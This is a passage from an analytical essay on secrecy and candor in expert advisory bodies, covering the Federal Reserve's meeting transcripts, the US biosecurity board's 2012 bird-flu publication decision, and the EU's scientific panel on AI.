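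Trust in health authorities and willingness to be vaccinated can move in opposite directions. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, surveyed large representative samples of Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read a plain account of its good or bad features. Learning about the bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

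*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar split between trust and persuasion in one of two British experiments. People rated a balanced message about nuclear power as more trustworthy than a persuasive one, but the persuasive message won more support for nuclear power. For COVID-19 vaccines, the two messages did equally well on trust and on willingness to be vaccinated.

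Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust slightly, depending on how experts express it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the message expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range. A panel that follows Hallett's advice to state its confidence might therefore keep more trust by publishing a range for the doubling time than by calling its estimate "low confidence".

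Hiding uncertainty can also backfire. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, tested messages about COVID-19 projections on Americans. Playing down the uncertainty increased support for science-based policy in the short term, but the gain could shrink or reverse once the projections changed. However, stressing the uncertainty reduced trust in some of their experiments.

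These experiments tested the effect of what experts tell the public, but not the effect of letting the public watch them argue or read a colleague's dissent. Pillay may have been right that publishing Pollock's objections would have made Independent SAGE less persuasive. But if people respond to dissent as they did to being told about a vaccine's bad features, the group might have gained some trust in return.

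## The Federal Reserve's transcripts and the candor of its policymakers

SAGE's minutes left out most disagreement, so they cannot show whether its scientists became more guarded once the government began publishing them. By contrast, the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has nearly complete transcripts of its private meetings since 1976. Until October 1993, most members believed that no word-for-word record survived. Since then, they have expected the public to read their remarks about five years later. Researchers can compare how the same people argued before and after that change.

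The FOMC makes decisions, whereas an advisory body's advice can be rejected. However, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, describe the committee under Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006, as working "rather like an advisory committee", because it rarely if ever adopted a policy he opposed. It has 19 members when every seat is filled: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at any one time. Like the members of a risk panel, FOMC members interpret uncertain evidence in front of colleagues and have professional reputations to protect.

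### How the transcripts came to light

The Fed had once published records that named speakers. From 1967 its staff wrote a Memorandum of Discussion for each meeting and released it after five years. In 1975 a law student sued to see recent records sooner. Arthur Burns, then the chairman, feared that the memorandum would attract more lawsuits, and the committee abolished it in 1976. Its replacement used phrases such as "a number of members felt". According to *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, the new record of the January 1977 meeting had 31 pages, while the memorandum for a meeting a year earlier had 123.

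Staff also taped the meetings and transcribed the recordings to help them write the minutes. They reused the tapes, but Burns told them to keep the transcripts in case the Fed ever had to revive the memorandum. Later, nobody would authorize destroying them, partly because President Nixon's tapes had made the subject sensitive. The transcripts accumulated for 17 years and were eventually kept in four locked file drawers near Greenspan's office.

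In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, chairman of the House Banking Committee, was pressing the Fed to videotape its meetings and release the video within about two months, and he called the FOMC's members to testify. On a conference call on October 15, Greenspan told them that the staff held raw transcripts going back more than ten years, which surprised several of them. Four days later he told Gonzalez's committee that staff made an "unedited transcript" from tapes of the meetings. But when congressmen asked about permanent records, he stressed that staff recorded over the tapes, and mentioned only "rough notes". Greenspan had disclosed the transcripts, but his answers made them easy to miss, and the Texas Observer (1994) wrongly reported that no witness had disclosed them. The Wall Street Journal mentioned the transcripts in one sentence near the end of an article on page 16. They reached the front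 pages a week later, after Gonzalez accused the Fed of "a code of silence".

By then the Fed had few options. Federal records law covered the transcripts, so the Fed could not simply destroy them, and Gonzalez could subpoena them. The Justice Department had also just told agencies to favor disclosure when answering freedom-of-information requests. On November 16 the FOMC agreed to release its old transcripts after five years. The committee split evenly over whether future meetings should have transcripts, a revived memorandum or fuller minutes, but Greenspan thought it was "the wrong time to turn off the tape". In February 1995 the committee formally adopted the five-year rule for future transcripts too.

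Nobody had worked out how long a delay experts need to speak freely. According to Todd, several members thought three years would be enough, and the Fed chose five mainly because Greenspan and others believed it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend. Notes on the Crises (2026), drawing on internal memos and Greenspan's oral history interviews, describes the offer to publish after five years as an attempt to avoid conceding more when the Fed was already losing. The actual delay is often longer because the Fed releases a whole year's transcripts together. Those for 2010 came out in January 2016.

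### Why an honest expert might conform

Greenspan had warned Congress that members would stop trying out half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economists have tried to work out when experts' concern for their reputations would have this effect. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguished between seeing what an expert does and seeing the consequences. Seeing her actions can hurt the person relying on her, because it can lead the expert to do what observers expect of an able expert.

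Suppose, for example, that an adviser has to say whether inflation will fall or rise, and everyone initially thinks a fall is 70% likely. If the adviser is able, her private evidence is right 90% of the time. If she is not, it is right 50% of the time. The two cases are equally likely, and she does not know which applies to her. Observers want to know how able she is, and they expect her to report her evidence honestly.

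An able adviser's evidence points to a fall in inflation 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), compared with 50% for a less able adviser. Observers who hear an adviser predict a fall therefore put the probability that she is able at 0.57 (0.66/(0.66 + 0.50)). If she predicts a rise, they put it at 0.40 (0.34/(0.34 + 0.50)). An adviser whose evidence points to a rise will therefore look more competent if she hides that evidence and predicts a fall, as long as observers never find out what inflation did.

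If observers do find out whether she was right, the probability they assign to her being able rises to 0.64 after a correct prediction and drops to 0.17 after a wrong one. Her own evidence, which has a 70% chance of being right, exactly cancels the initial 70% chance of a fall, so she now considers the two outcomes equally likely. Whichever she predicts, she can expect observers' probability that she is able to average 0.40, so she no longer gains anything by predicting a fall.

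An adviser's honesty helps whoever takes the advice. If advisers are honest, a listener can put the probability of a fall at 84% after hearing an adviser predict a fall, and at 50% after hearing an adviser predict a rise. If all advisers predict a fall whatever their evidence, the listener learns nothing and stays at 70%.

Showing observers the outcome does not always remove the pressure to conform. If the initial chance of a fall were 80%, an adviser with contrary evidence would still put it at 63% and would expect to look better by predicting a fall. Experts who know their own ability may behave differently. In the original example, an adviser who knew her evidence was right 90% of the time would put the chance of a rise at 79% and have good reason to say so. Observers might then start to treat unpopular predictions as a sign of talent, which would tempt weaker advisers to exaggerate their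 disagreement.

The five-year delay probably helps, because readers of an FOMC transcript already know what happened to inflation and employment. Prat found in a 2002 working paper that disclosing an expert's actions and disclosing their consequences can complement each other. But nobody learns what would have happened at a different interest rate, so readers in 1999 may be unable to tell whether a member who argued alone for a higher rate in 1994 was right.

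### Voiced dissent

Votes reveal little of the disagreement on Greenspan's FOMC, which had a strong norm of consensus. The economist Ellen Meade therefore read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed or argued for a higher or lower one. The 1,205 stated preferences she recorded showed much more dissent than the votes did.

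*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses the Federal Reserve's transcripts to test a model in which members think about their careers when deciding whether to disagree. It finds that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal after they learned of the transcripts.

Such a comparison is hard to interpret because much else changed around the same time. The earlier years included a recession and a long series of interest rate cuts, while the later years were a period of growth, so members may have had less to disagree about. In February 1994 the FOMC also began announcing changes in interest rates immediately instead of weeks later. Either change could have altered what members were willing to say, even if nobody had found the transcripts.

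### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing newer members with longer-serving ones. A transcript is unlikely to do much to the established reputation of someone who has spent 25 years at the Fed, but a newcomer has more to gain or lose. If reputational concern matters, publication should therefore have changed newcomers' behavior more, whereas a recession would affect what every member talked about.

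Publishing the transcripts could affect members in two ways. Members who know that outsiders will read their remarks have a reason to prepare more thoroughly, which economists call the discipline effect, but they also have a reason to conform. The structure of the meetings helps separate the two effects. Members first described the state of the economy, usually from material they had spent weeks gathering. Greenspan then proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare and a clear position to agree or disagree with. Better preparation should therefore show up mainly in the economic discussion, and conformity in the policy discussion.

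To measure what members talked about, the researchers used a program that sorts words into topics according to how often they occur together. It found 40 topics in the transcripts of 149 meetings, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices, and estimated how much of each member's speech belonged to each one. They also counted statements, questions and numbers. Their main analysis covered the 19 people who were on the committee in late 1993, in the four years before and after the change. For each feature of speech, *y*, they estimated:

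*y* = member + meeting + *η* × experience + *φ* × (experience × after)

The first term accounts for each member's usual way of speaking, and the second for anything that affected everyone at a given meeting. Experience is the member's years in the Federal Reserve System, and "after" is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The key coefficient, *φ*, measures how the gap between newcomers and veterans changed once members knew about the transcripts. For the count of numbers in the economic discussion, *φ* was −0.21, so a newcomer's use of numbers rose by about four per meeting (0.21 × 20) relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience.

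The table gives these changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. Figures in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

| Newcomers compared with members who had 20 more years' experience | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data topics | +24% | (+6%) |
| Statements made | (−6%) | −34% |
| Questions asked | (−3%) | −52% |
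| Similarity to the committee's average choice of topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Predicted chance of not voicing dissent | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data to the economic discussion and raised subjects that their colleagues did not. In the policy discussion they spoke less often, asked far fewer questions and kept closer to the topics everyone else was discussing. This pattern fits both effects. It also resembles what happened when FDA committees voted in turn, where temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account.

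The direct evidence on dissent is weaker. The 3.5% figure was predicted from the topics that tended to accompany disagreement in Meade's records. When Hansen and colleagues used the recorded dissents instead, newcomers' dissent fell more than veterans', but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found no significant change in predicted dissent across the committee as a whole. Meade and Stasavage may still be right that members disagreed less openly, but the fall in newcomers' statements and questions is firmer evidence that publication inhibited debate.

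### Testing the assumptions

Both studies depend on the news having surprised the members. Hansen and colleagues identified four members who had learned of the transcripts earlier in 1993, and Todd thinks that some governors had probably known for years. If members were already being careful, including them would make the change look smaller than it was. Most of the effects grew when Hansen and colleagues left out those four. Members who knew that a transcript was in a locked drawer also did not necessarily expect the public to read it.

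According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, staff also began lightly editing speakers' words with the 1994 meetings. If they removed short interruptions, members would appear to have spoken less often than they did. Editing could therefore account for part of the decline across the whole committee, whose statements in the policy discussion fell by 16% and questions by 29%. It is less likely to explain the gap between newcomers and veterans, unless the editors treated the two groups differently.

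The researchers also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when there should have been no effect. They found only one statistically significant effect, on the number of words spoken in the policy discussion. But the estimated rise in newcomers' relative use of numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5% after the fake date, almost the same as the 48% after the real one. The placebo estimate was much less precise, and the researchers attributed it to noise, but it still makes the 48% weak evidence that members prepared better. The figures for data topics and for numbers in the policy discussion are more convincing, because both moved in the opposite direction in the placebo test.

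Another limitation of comparing newcomers with veterans is that it measures only how much more newcomers changed, so if publication made everyone equally cautious, the method would not detect it. The general change in tone may have been considerable. Todd writes that even a casual reader will notice many members becoming more formal once they knew about the transcripts.

### Preparation against conformity

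Better preparation gives a committee more information, but members who conform withhold some of it. To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence with a method similar to PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later discuss the topics she raised. If newcomers had become too timid to say anything useful, their scores should have fallen.

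Newcomers' influence on the rest of the committee within a meeting rose by 2% to 7% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity between topics. From one meeting to the next, their influence on the committee rose by 1% to 5.5%, and their influence on Greenspan by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was larger than the loss from conformity.

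The figures for influence between meetings may have another explanation. The researchers compared what a member said in one policy discussion with what colleagues said in the next. Newcomers were already keeping closer to the committee's usual topics in policy discussions, and committees often return to the same topics, so a newcomer who merely repeated what everyone else was saying could score as more influential six weeks later. The figures within meetings are harder to explain this way, because they start from the economic discussion, where newcomers had moved away from their colleagues' topics. They support the researchers' conclusion better, but the evidence that newcomers gained influence over Greenspan within a meeting is weak.

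Members can also influence what a committee discusses without giving good advice. Hansen and colleagues say their results do not show that American monetary policy improved after 1993. The FDA researchers could at least count how many recommended drugs later proved unsafe, but interest rate decisions have no similar test, because a good decision may lead to a bad outcome.

### Debate outside the meeting

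Members who dislike arguing on the record can do so before the recording starts. Calomiris (2020) thinks that the Fed negotiates potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and points to the governors' votes. Governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013 but only four times after 1993, a fall from more than five dissents a year to one every five years. Regional presidents dissented 72 times from 1994 to 2013, or 3.6 times a year, compared with about 4.6 a year before.

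The governors work in the same buildings as the chairman, which makes private discussion easy, while the Reserve Bank presidents work in 12 cities across the country. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris's figures are therefore consistent with debate moving from meetings to private discussions, but they don't prove that publishing the transcripts caused this. Governors may have stopped dissenting, for example, because Greenspan became more dominant or because President Clinton appointed people who agreed with Greenspan.

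Hansen and colleagues doubted that private meetings explained their results. The FOMC tries to follow the spirit of the Sunshine Act, which would not allow the whole committee to meet informally beforehand, and the researchers' results became stronger when they left out every governor except Greenspan. This shows that the presidents changed how they spoke in the meeting, but not how much the governors had already settled before it began. A public record of a committee's debate is less informative if the members who disagree have already made a deal.

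### Laboratory evidence

Experimenters can change the rules on secrecy while holding everything else constant, which the Fed's history does not allow. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modeled a committee whose members want to appear competent and whose private information differs in accuracy. The members discuss what they know and then vote. Fehrler and Hughes tested the model in a laboratory under three levels of transparency and found that openness made committees worse at combining their information, in both discussion and voting.

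Reluctance to admit ignorance can do a lot of harm when some members know much more than others. Suppose a committee has one member who is right 90% of the time and two who are only guessing. If the two admit this and defer to their colleague, the committee is right 90% of the time. If they are too embarrassed to admit it and vote on their guesses, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Discussion is supposed to reveal whose evidence is good, which requires some members to admit in front of others that theirs is not.

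This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that publication helped the FOMC on balance, because the two studies measured different things. Participants in the experiment receive their information from the researchers and cannot prepare better, so the design can detect conformity but not the discipline effect. A laboratory also cannot reproduce a five-year delay or a career at a central bank. Together, the studies suggest that openness is most harmful when members already have all the evidence they will get, and most helpful when it makes them look for more. A drug panel that receives its briefing documents shortly before the meeting may be more like the laboratory than the Fed, although its members can still choose how carefully to read them.

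### Publishing part of the discussion

Hansen and colleagues proposed that central banks publish the parts of a meeting that members prepare for and keep the more spontaneous parts private. The Bank of England already does something similar. Its Monetary Policy Committee used to spend the first day of a meeting in free debate and the second reading out prepared statements. In 2014 Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed its practices, and in 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but none of the first.

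Members still have a reason to prepare under this arrangement, because they know that outsiders will eventually check their arguments. But outsiders cannot see which arguments changed anyone's mind, or whether a member kept quiet about a doubt on the first day. The members' conclusions may be well documented even if the debate behind them was poor. The Fed's results also do not divide as neatly as the proposal implies, because newcomers' use of numbers rose more in the policy discussion than in the economic one.

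Warsh became the Fed's chairman in 2026. In an interview published that May, he complained that the tape recorder "still looms large" and said that "we need a family fight" (Reuters, *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate*, 2026). He wanted members who were only 60% sure of a decision to argue for it as if they were 95% sure. At his first press conference as chairman, on June 17, he announced five task forces, including one on communications, and said he hoped most would finish by year's end (Reuters, *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*, 2026). He would not say which practices he wanted to change (American Banker, *'We have a task force for that'*). Meade, who was later a senior adviser at the Fed for many years, expects him to seek more open debate in meetings (Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*).

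Restricting the transcripts might bring back some of the questions that newcomers stopped asking, but members have other reasons to hold back. An article from the University of Texas (2025) describes FOMC members as disagreeing often and persistently about how the economy works, and attributes their united front largely to the power of the chair. A member reluctant to contradict the chair will be just as reluctant when the meeting is not recorded.

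## The US biosecurity board and the 2011–2012 bird flu papers

The Federal Reserve can release five-year-old transcripts because old arguments about interest rates endanger nobody. In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had to advise on two scientific papers containing information that might have helped someone start a pandemic, so it could not discuss them in public as an FDA committee discusses a drug trial. The board met in private in March 2012 and reversed its advice, and one of its members accused officials of arranging the result.

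### The board and its question

The board advises the health department and other federal agencies on "dual-use" biology, research that people could use for good or harm. Its official page on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) website, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, describes a committee of up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Officials from the defense, intelligence and other departments attend without a vote. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the board to meet and vote in public unless the health secretary has legal grounds to close the meeting. NIH, the government's medical research agency, supplies the staff, and an NIH employee approves every agenda. NIH had also funded both bird flu studies.

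The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Governments had good reason to want that result published, since it showed that they needed to prepare, but the methods might have helped someone make such a virus.

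### The 2011 recommendation

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors, who were free to reject it.

*Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints the official statements and a January 2012 article in which 22 board members explained their reasoning. They had agreed unanimously on the recommendation, which they called unprecedented in the life sciences, and judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that the board also feared full publication would draw more laboratories into working on the viruses and so make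 an accidental release more likely.

The World Health Organization (WHO) warned on December 30, 2011, that the research must not undermine an agreement its member states had reached that May after years of negotiation. Under the agreement, countries where dangerous flu viruses occur would share samples, and those who received the samples would share the benefits. Both teams had obtained their viruses through a WHO network. In January 2012 the researchers themselves announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work to allow time for an international discussion.

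### Sharing the full papers with selected readers

The board's compromise depended on the government's promise to share the missing details, through a secure channel, with health officials and flu researchers who had a legitimate need for them. In December 2011 NIH announced that the government was working on the channel. By spring, officials had concluded that they could not build it quickly, if at all, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

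The board acknowledged in its March report that such a system raised complex questions, many of them legal. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, in countries with very different laboratories and governments. Too short a list would exclude people who monitored the virus where it was circulating, but each added name would increase the risk of a leak.

If each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the paper, whether on purpose or through a hacked computer, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 recipients (1 − 0.995²⁰) and 63% with 200. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a paper shared widely enough to help surveillance in many countries may not stay secret for long. By early 2012 the manuscripts had already passed through two research groups, two journals, their peer reviewers and a board of more than 20 people.

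Choosing who could read the full details would also have been a diplomatic problem. If the United States had refused to share them with a country that had supplied virus samples, that country would have had a reason to stop sending more.

### The closed meeting of March 2012

In February the WHO held a meeting on the papers, where participants favored full publication. The researchers presented unpublished data there, clarified some points and then revised their manuscripts. The US government asked the board to consider the new versions in a closed session on March 29 and 30.

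NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members read the revised papers, questioned the authors, and heard from flu experts, public health officials, journal editors and security specialists. They also received a classified briefing and new information, not yet public, about how the virus was spreading. Any of this would have been very difficult to do in an open meeting.

The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications. It warned that the final text should not include any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air.

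The board's general rule was to support open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Fouchier's revised paper met the first condition.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | Probably not, because the viruses it described did not seem to be both highly lethal and transmissible by air | Yes, because the viruses seemed about as dangerous as the natural strain and could also spread |
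| Would the data help disease surveillance? | They might improve it, and help officials choose vaccines and assess new strains | Perhaps, but not soon, and they might distract from changes that matter more in nature |
| What would withholding the data do? | It could damage international cooperation against flu | Cooperation matters, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to come quickly |

Eighteen people who had read the same manuscript and heard from the same authors disagreed about how dangerous the virus was, a scientific question. They disagreed less about values. Both sides thought international cooperation was important and wanted the government to develop a secure way of sharing sensitive research. The board wrote that the need for one had "never been more apparent".

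The health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Osterholm's letter and NIH's reply

Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. On April 12 he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, and copied it to the other members. Someone leaked it to *Science* and *Nature*. The fullest account of the letter is *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by the news service of CIDRAP, Osterholm's own center.

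Osterholm wrote that the agenda and list of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. He thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a difficult position than in weighing the risks. He made several specific complaints:

- The experts who told the board how hard the work would be to copy did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them.
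- Nobody from frontline bird flu surveillance was there to assess the claim that the data would help them. Experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that it would change little without major new resources.
- The classified briefing was "incomplete" and even "useless". It left out the risk that irresponsible researchers would repeat the work without proper precautions.
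- No one presented data on whether the findings would help in developing vaccines or drugs.

Patterson replied on April 25. She wrote that the agenda's only purpose was a rigorous scientific discussion and that there was "no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee". Her office had sent members a draft agenda on March 21 and could find no comments from Osterholm. An Agriculture Department official and the WHO's assistant director-general for health security had represented surveillance. Many members had told her that the security briefing was "thorough and helpful". She added that Osterholm had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments himself.

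Osterholm had eight days to object to the agenda, and if he did not, his accusation that officials designed the outcome is harder to accept. Other replies are weaker. A senior WHO official is not the same as someone who collects samples from sick poultry, and a board member making a case to his colleagues is a poor substitute for an outside expert with no stake in the result. The two accounts are incompatible on one point. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that Osterholm said he had recommended several disinterested scientists whom NIH did not invite, while Patterson said that her office had received no such suggestions.

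Only one other member seems to have commented publicly on the letter. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, told *Science* that it made "very valid points" that deserved further discussion. Because both members were dissenters, their agreement is weak evidence that the agenda was biased. The twelve members in the majority were unlikely to complain about a meeting whose outcome they supported, so their apparent silence is little evidence that the agenda was fair.

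A more basic objection is that the board's choices were limited. According to Maher, officials had decided before the meeting that redaction was too difficult and had essentially ruled it out, which left members to vote for full publication or none. The board's formal task was still to advise on the extent to which the information should be communicated, so in principle it could have recommended a partial version. In practice, there was no secure channel for the details, so members who still preferred the December compromise could not vote for it. The 12 to 6 vote therefore does not show how many members thought full publication was the best policy and how many merely thought it better than suppressing the paper altogether. FDA committee members who wanted to vote "yes, but" had a similar problem.

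### What outsiders could check

The board's short first statement, on March 30, cited new evidence that the findings could help surveillance but did not elaborate, as CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* noted. The fuller report that followed was better than anything SAGE published in early 2020. It gave the vote on each paper and set out the minority's reasons next to the majority's, without naming anyone. Once the journals had published the papers, other virologists could judge which side had described the viruses correctly.

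Outsiders could not judge the process because the report described the invited speakers by type, such as "influenza experts", without listing their names or interests. NIH's online list of the board's meetings, which goes back to 2005, omits the one in March 2012, perhaps because it covers only open meetings. An attendance list and a statement of each speaker's interests would have largely settled whether the board heard mainly from people with a stake in publication, without helping anyone make a virus.

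NIH also extended the secrecy that protected the science to a dispute over an agenda. It at first refused to give journalists Patterson's letter, which presented its side, and relented only after sharing it with Congress, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). NIH evidently did not think the letter dangerous, since it then gave copies to reporters who asked.

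Osterholm's letter shows the opposite failure. Along with his complaints about procedure, he mentioned that Fouchier had told the closed meeting about a further result that was not in the manuscript. Osterholm rightly argued that the board would soon face the same question again, and that it had "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". But when the letter leaked, it revealed that the result existed. Members need a way to criticize a closed meeting without disclosing sensitive material, and the board seems to have had none.

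The effect of secrecy on the members' candor is less clear. A third of them voted against the majority on Fouchier's paper in March, so privacy did not produce the false unanimity that critics of closed meetings fear. The board had been unanimous in December. Nothing published shows whether members voted in turn or all at once, or how many changed their minds during the two-day meeting. The clearest drawback was that fewer people could contribute evidence. A surveillance worker who disagreed with the speakers at an FDA meeting could register to say so, but she could not have responded to the speakers at this meeting because she would not have known what they were saying.

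### For and against redaction

The best argument for withholding the methods was that a journal could still print them later, whereas publishing them was irreversible. The board's members also thought that most of the public benefit came from the basic finding, which the December plan would have released. Governments could take the threat seriously without knowing how to make the virus.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because redaction would have removed only what Bostrom calls the data hazard. The idea hazard would have remained, since a capable laboratory that knew the experiment had worked might have been able to repeat it. Redaction offers the most protection against people who could follow published instructions but could not work out the steps themselves. The crucial question was therefore how many such people there were, and Osterholm thought the board had heard no unbiased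 expert on it. Patterson replied that the board was made up of experts and had discussed the matter at length. That is true, but the meeting included outside specialists because the members did not know everything.

Redaction also attracts attention, and the board's December recommendation had made the two manuscripts famous by the time of the March vote. This is a reason to deal with dangerous research before anyone submits it to a journal, but a much weaker reason to publish the details once the manuscripts are famous, because the full text would still help an attacker more than a rumor would.

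The majority gave most weight to surveillance and international cooperation. Knowing which changes in a virus are worrying might help health officials notice them in samples from birds or people. The minority replied that existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible flu in time, and that viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in a laboratory. A *Nature* analysis that Maher mentions also found that surveillance programs would need other support before they could use such data. The practical benefit in 2012 was therefore real but probably small. The diplomatic argument was stronger because it did not depend on whether the data were useful. Patterson warned that the United States could appear to withhold vital health information from the regions most at risk.

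These problems would have been much smaller with a working channel for sharing the full text. Without one, redaction withheld the details from people working to prevent a pandemic as well as from anyone who wanted to cause one. The board could recommend a channel, but only governments could create it, and their failure to do so largely determined which advice was practical.

### The board and US policy since then

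The United States issued its first policy on overseeing dual-use research on March 29, 2012, the day the board's closed meeting began. The board had long argued that officials should identify dangerous research early, before a manuscript is ready to print. Later policies moved further in that direction.

The board became less active. Its official page lists no meetings between November 2012 and October 2014. In July 2014 NIH dismissed nearly half the members by e-mail, telling them this might come as "welcome news" (Begley and Morgan 2014). NIH called the change a routine rotation. The board then advised on "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, and in March 2023 it published proposals for a new oversight system. The government issued a revised policy in 2024, and the board was also asked to recommend ways to limit the misuse of computational biology,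 including how to test whether AI models can help with dangerous work and how to share such models and data responsibly.

The board's present status is unclear. The last meeting listed on its official page was on November 21, 2024, and the page names only five voting members. Its charter, filed on April 7, 2024, expires after two years unless the government renews it, and the page shows no renewal. Federal law still requires the board to exist.

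In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and NIH stopped accepting new proposals for it, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*. The full policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), bans federal funding for experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible in ways that could have serious consequences for society. It replaces the 2024 policy that the board's task on AI was tied to, and it does not mention the board.

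Proposals that might fall under the ban go to a new "independent third-party review body", which agencies had 90 days to set up. It must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The public learned less than this about the speakers in March 2012. The body must also report its recommendations every year, leaving out anything that could compromise security or commercial secrets. The policy does not require it to meet in public or to publish its votes or dissenting opinions.

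Reviewing research before it begins avoids some of the trouble of 2012, because there are no methods to redact if an experiment is never done. But it also makes the reviewers' reasons more sensitive, since a detailed list of rejected proposals would point readers to the experiments experts consider especially dangerous. The annual report will therefore have to be vague about some rejections, and scientists already find the rules hard to interpret. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who favor tighter regulation fear the policy's loose wording will confuse researchers. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are so broad that they will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

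Journals will still receive some hazardous results from privately funded or foreign laboratories, or from experiments that turn out unexpectedly. Under the policy, editors "could consider" reviewing these more strictly than usual. The policy does not create the secure channel the board asked for in 2012, so an editor who wanted to print a redacted paper would still have no official way to get the full version to the people who needed it.

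## The EU's scientific panel on AI and its confidentiality rules

The European Union's scientific panel on AI is a group of 60 independent experts who advise on the risks of the most capable AI models. Its rules provide for secure channels, whereas the American biosecurity board never got its secure channel for sharing sensitive research. One channel carries the panel's warnings to officials, and another lets a few members read AI developers' confidential documents. The rules are much less clear about what anyone else may learn about a warning.

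### What the panel can do

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules, and Article 68 sets up the scientific panel to help it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members advise on how to test models and on which ones pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They can also help national authorities on request.

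The panel's most important power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. Under Article 90, it may do so when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to meet those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

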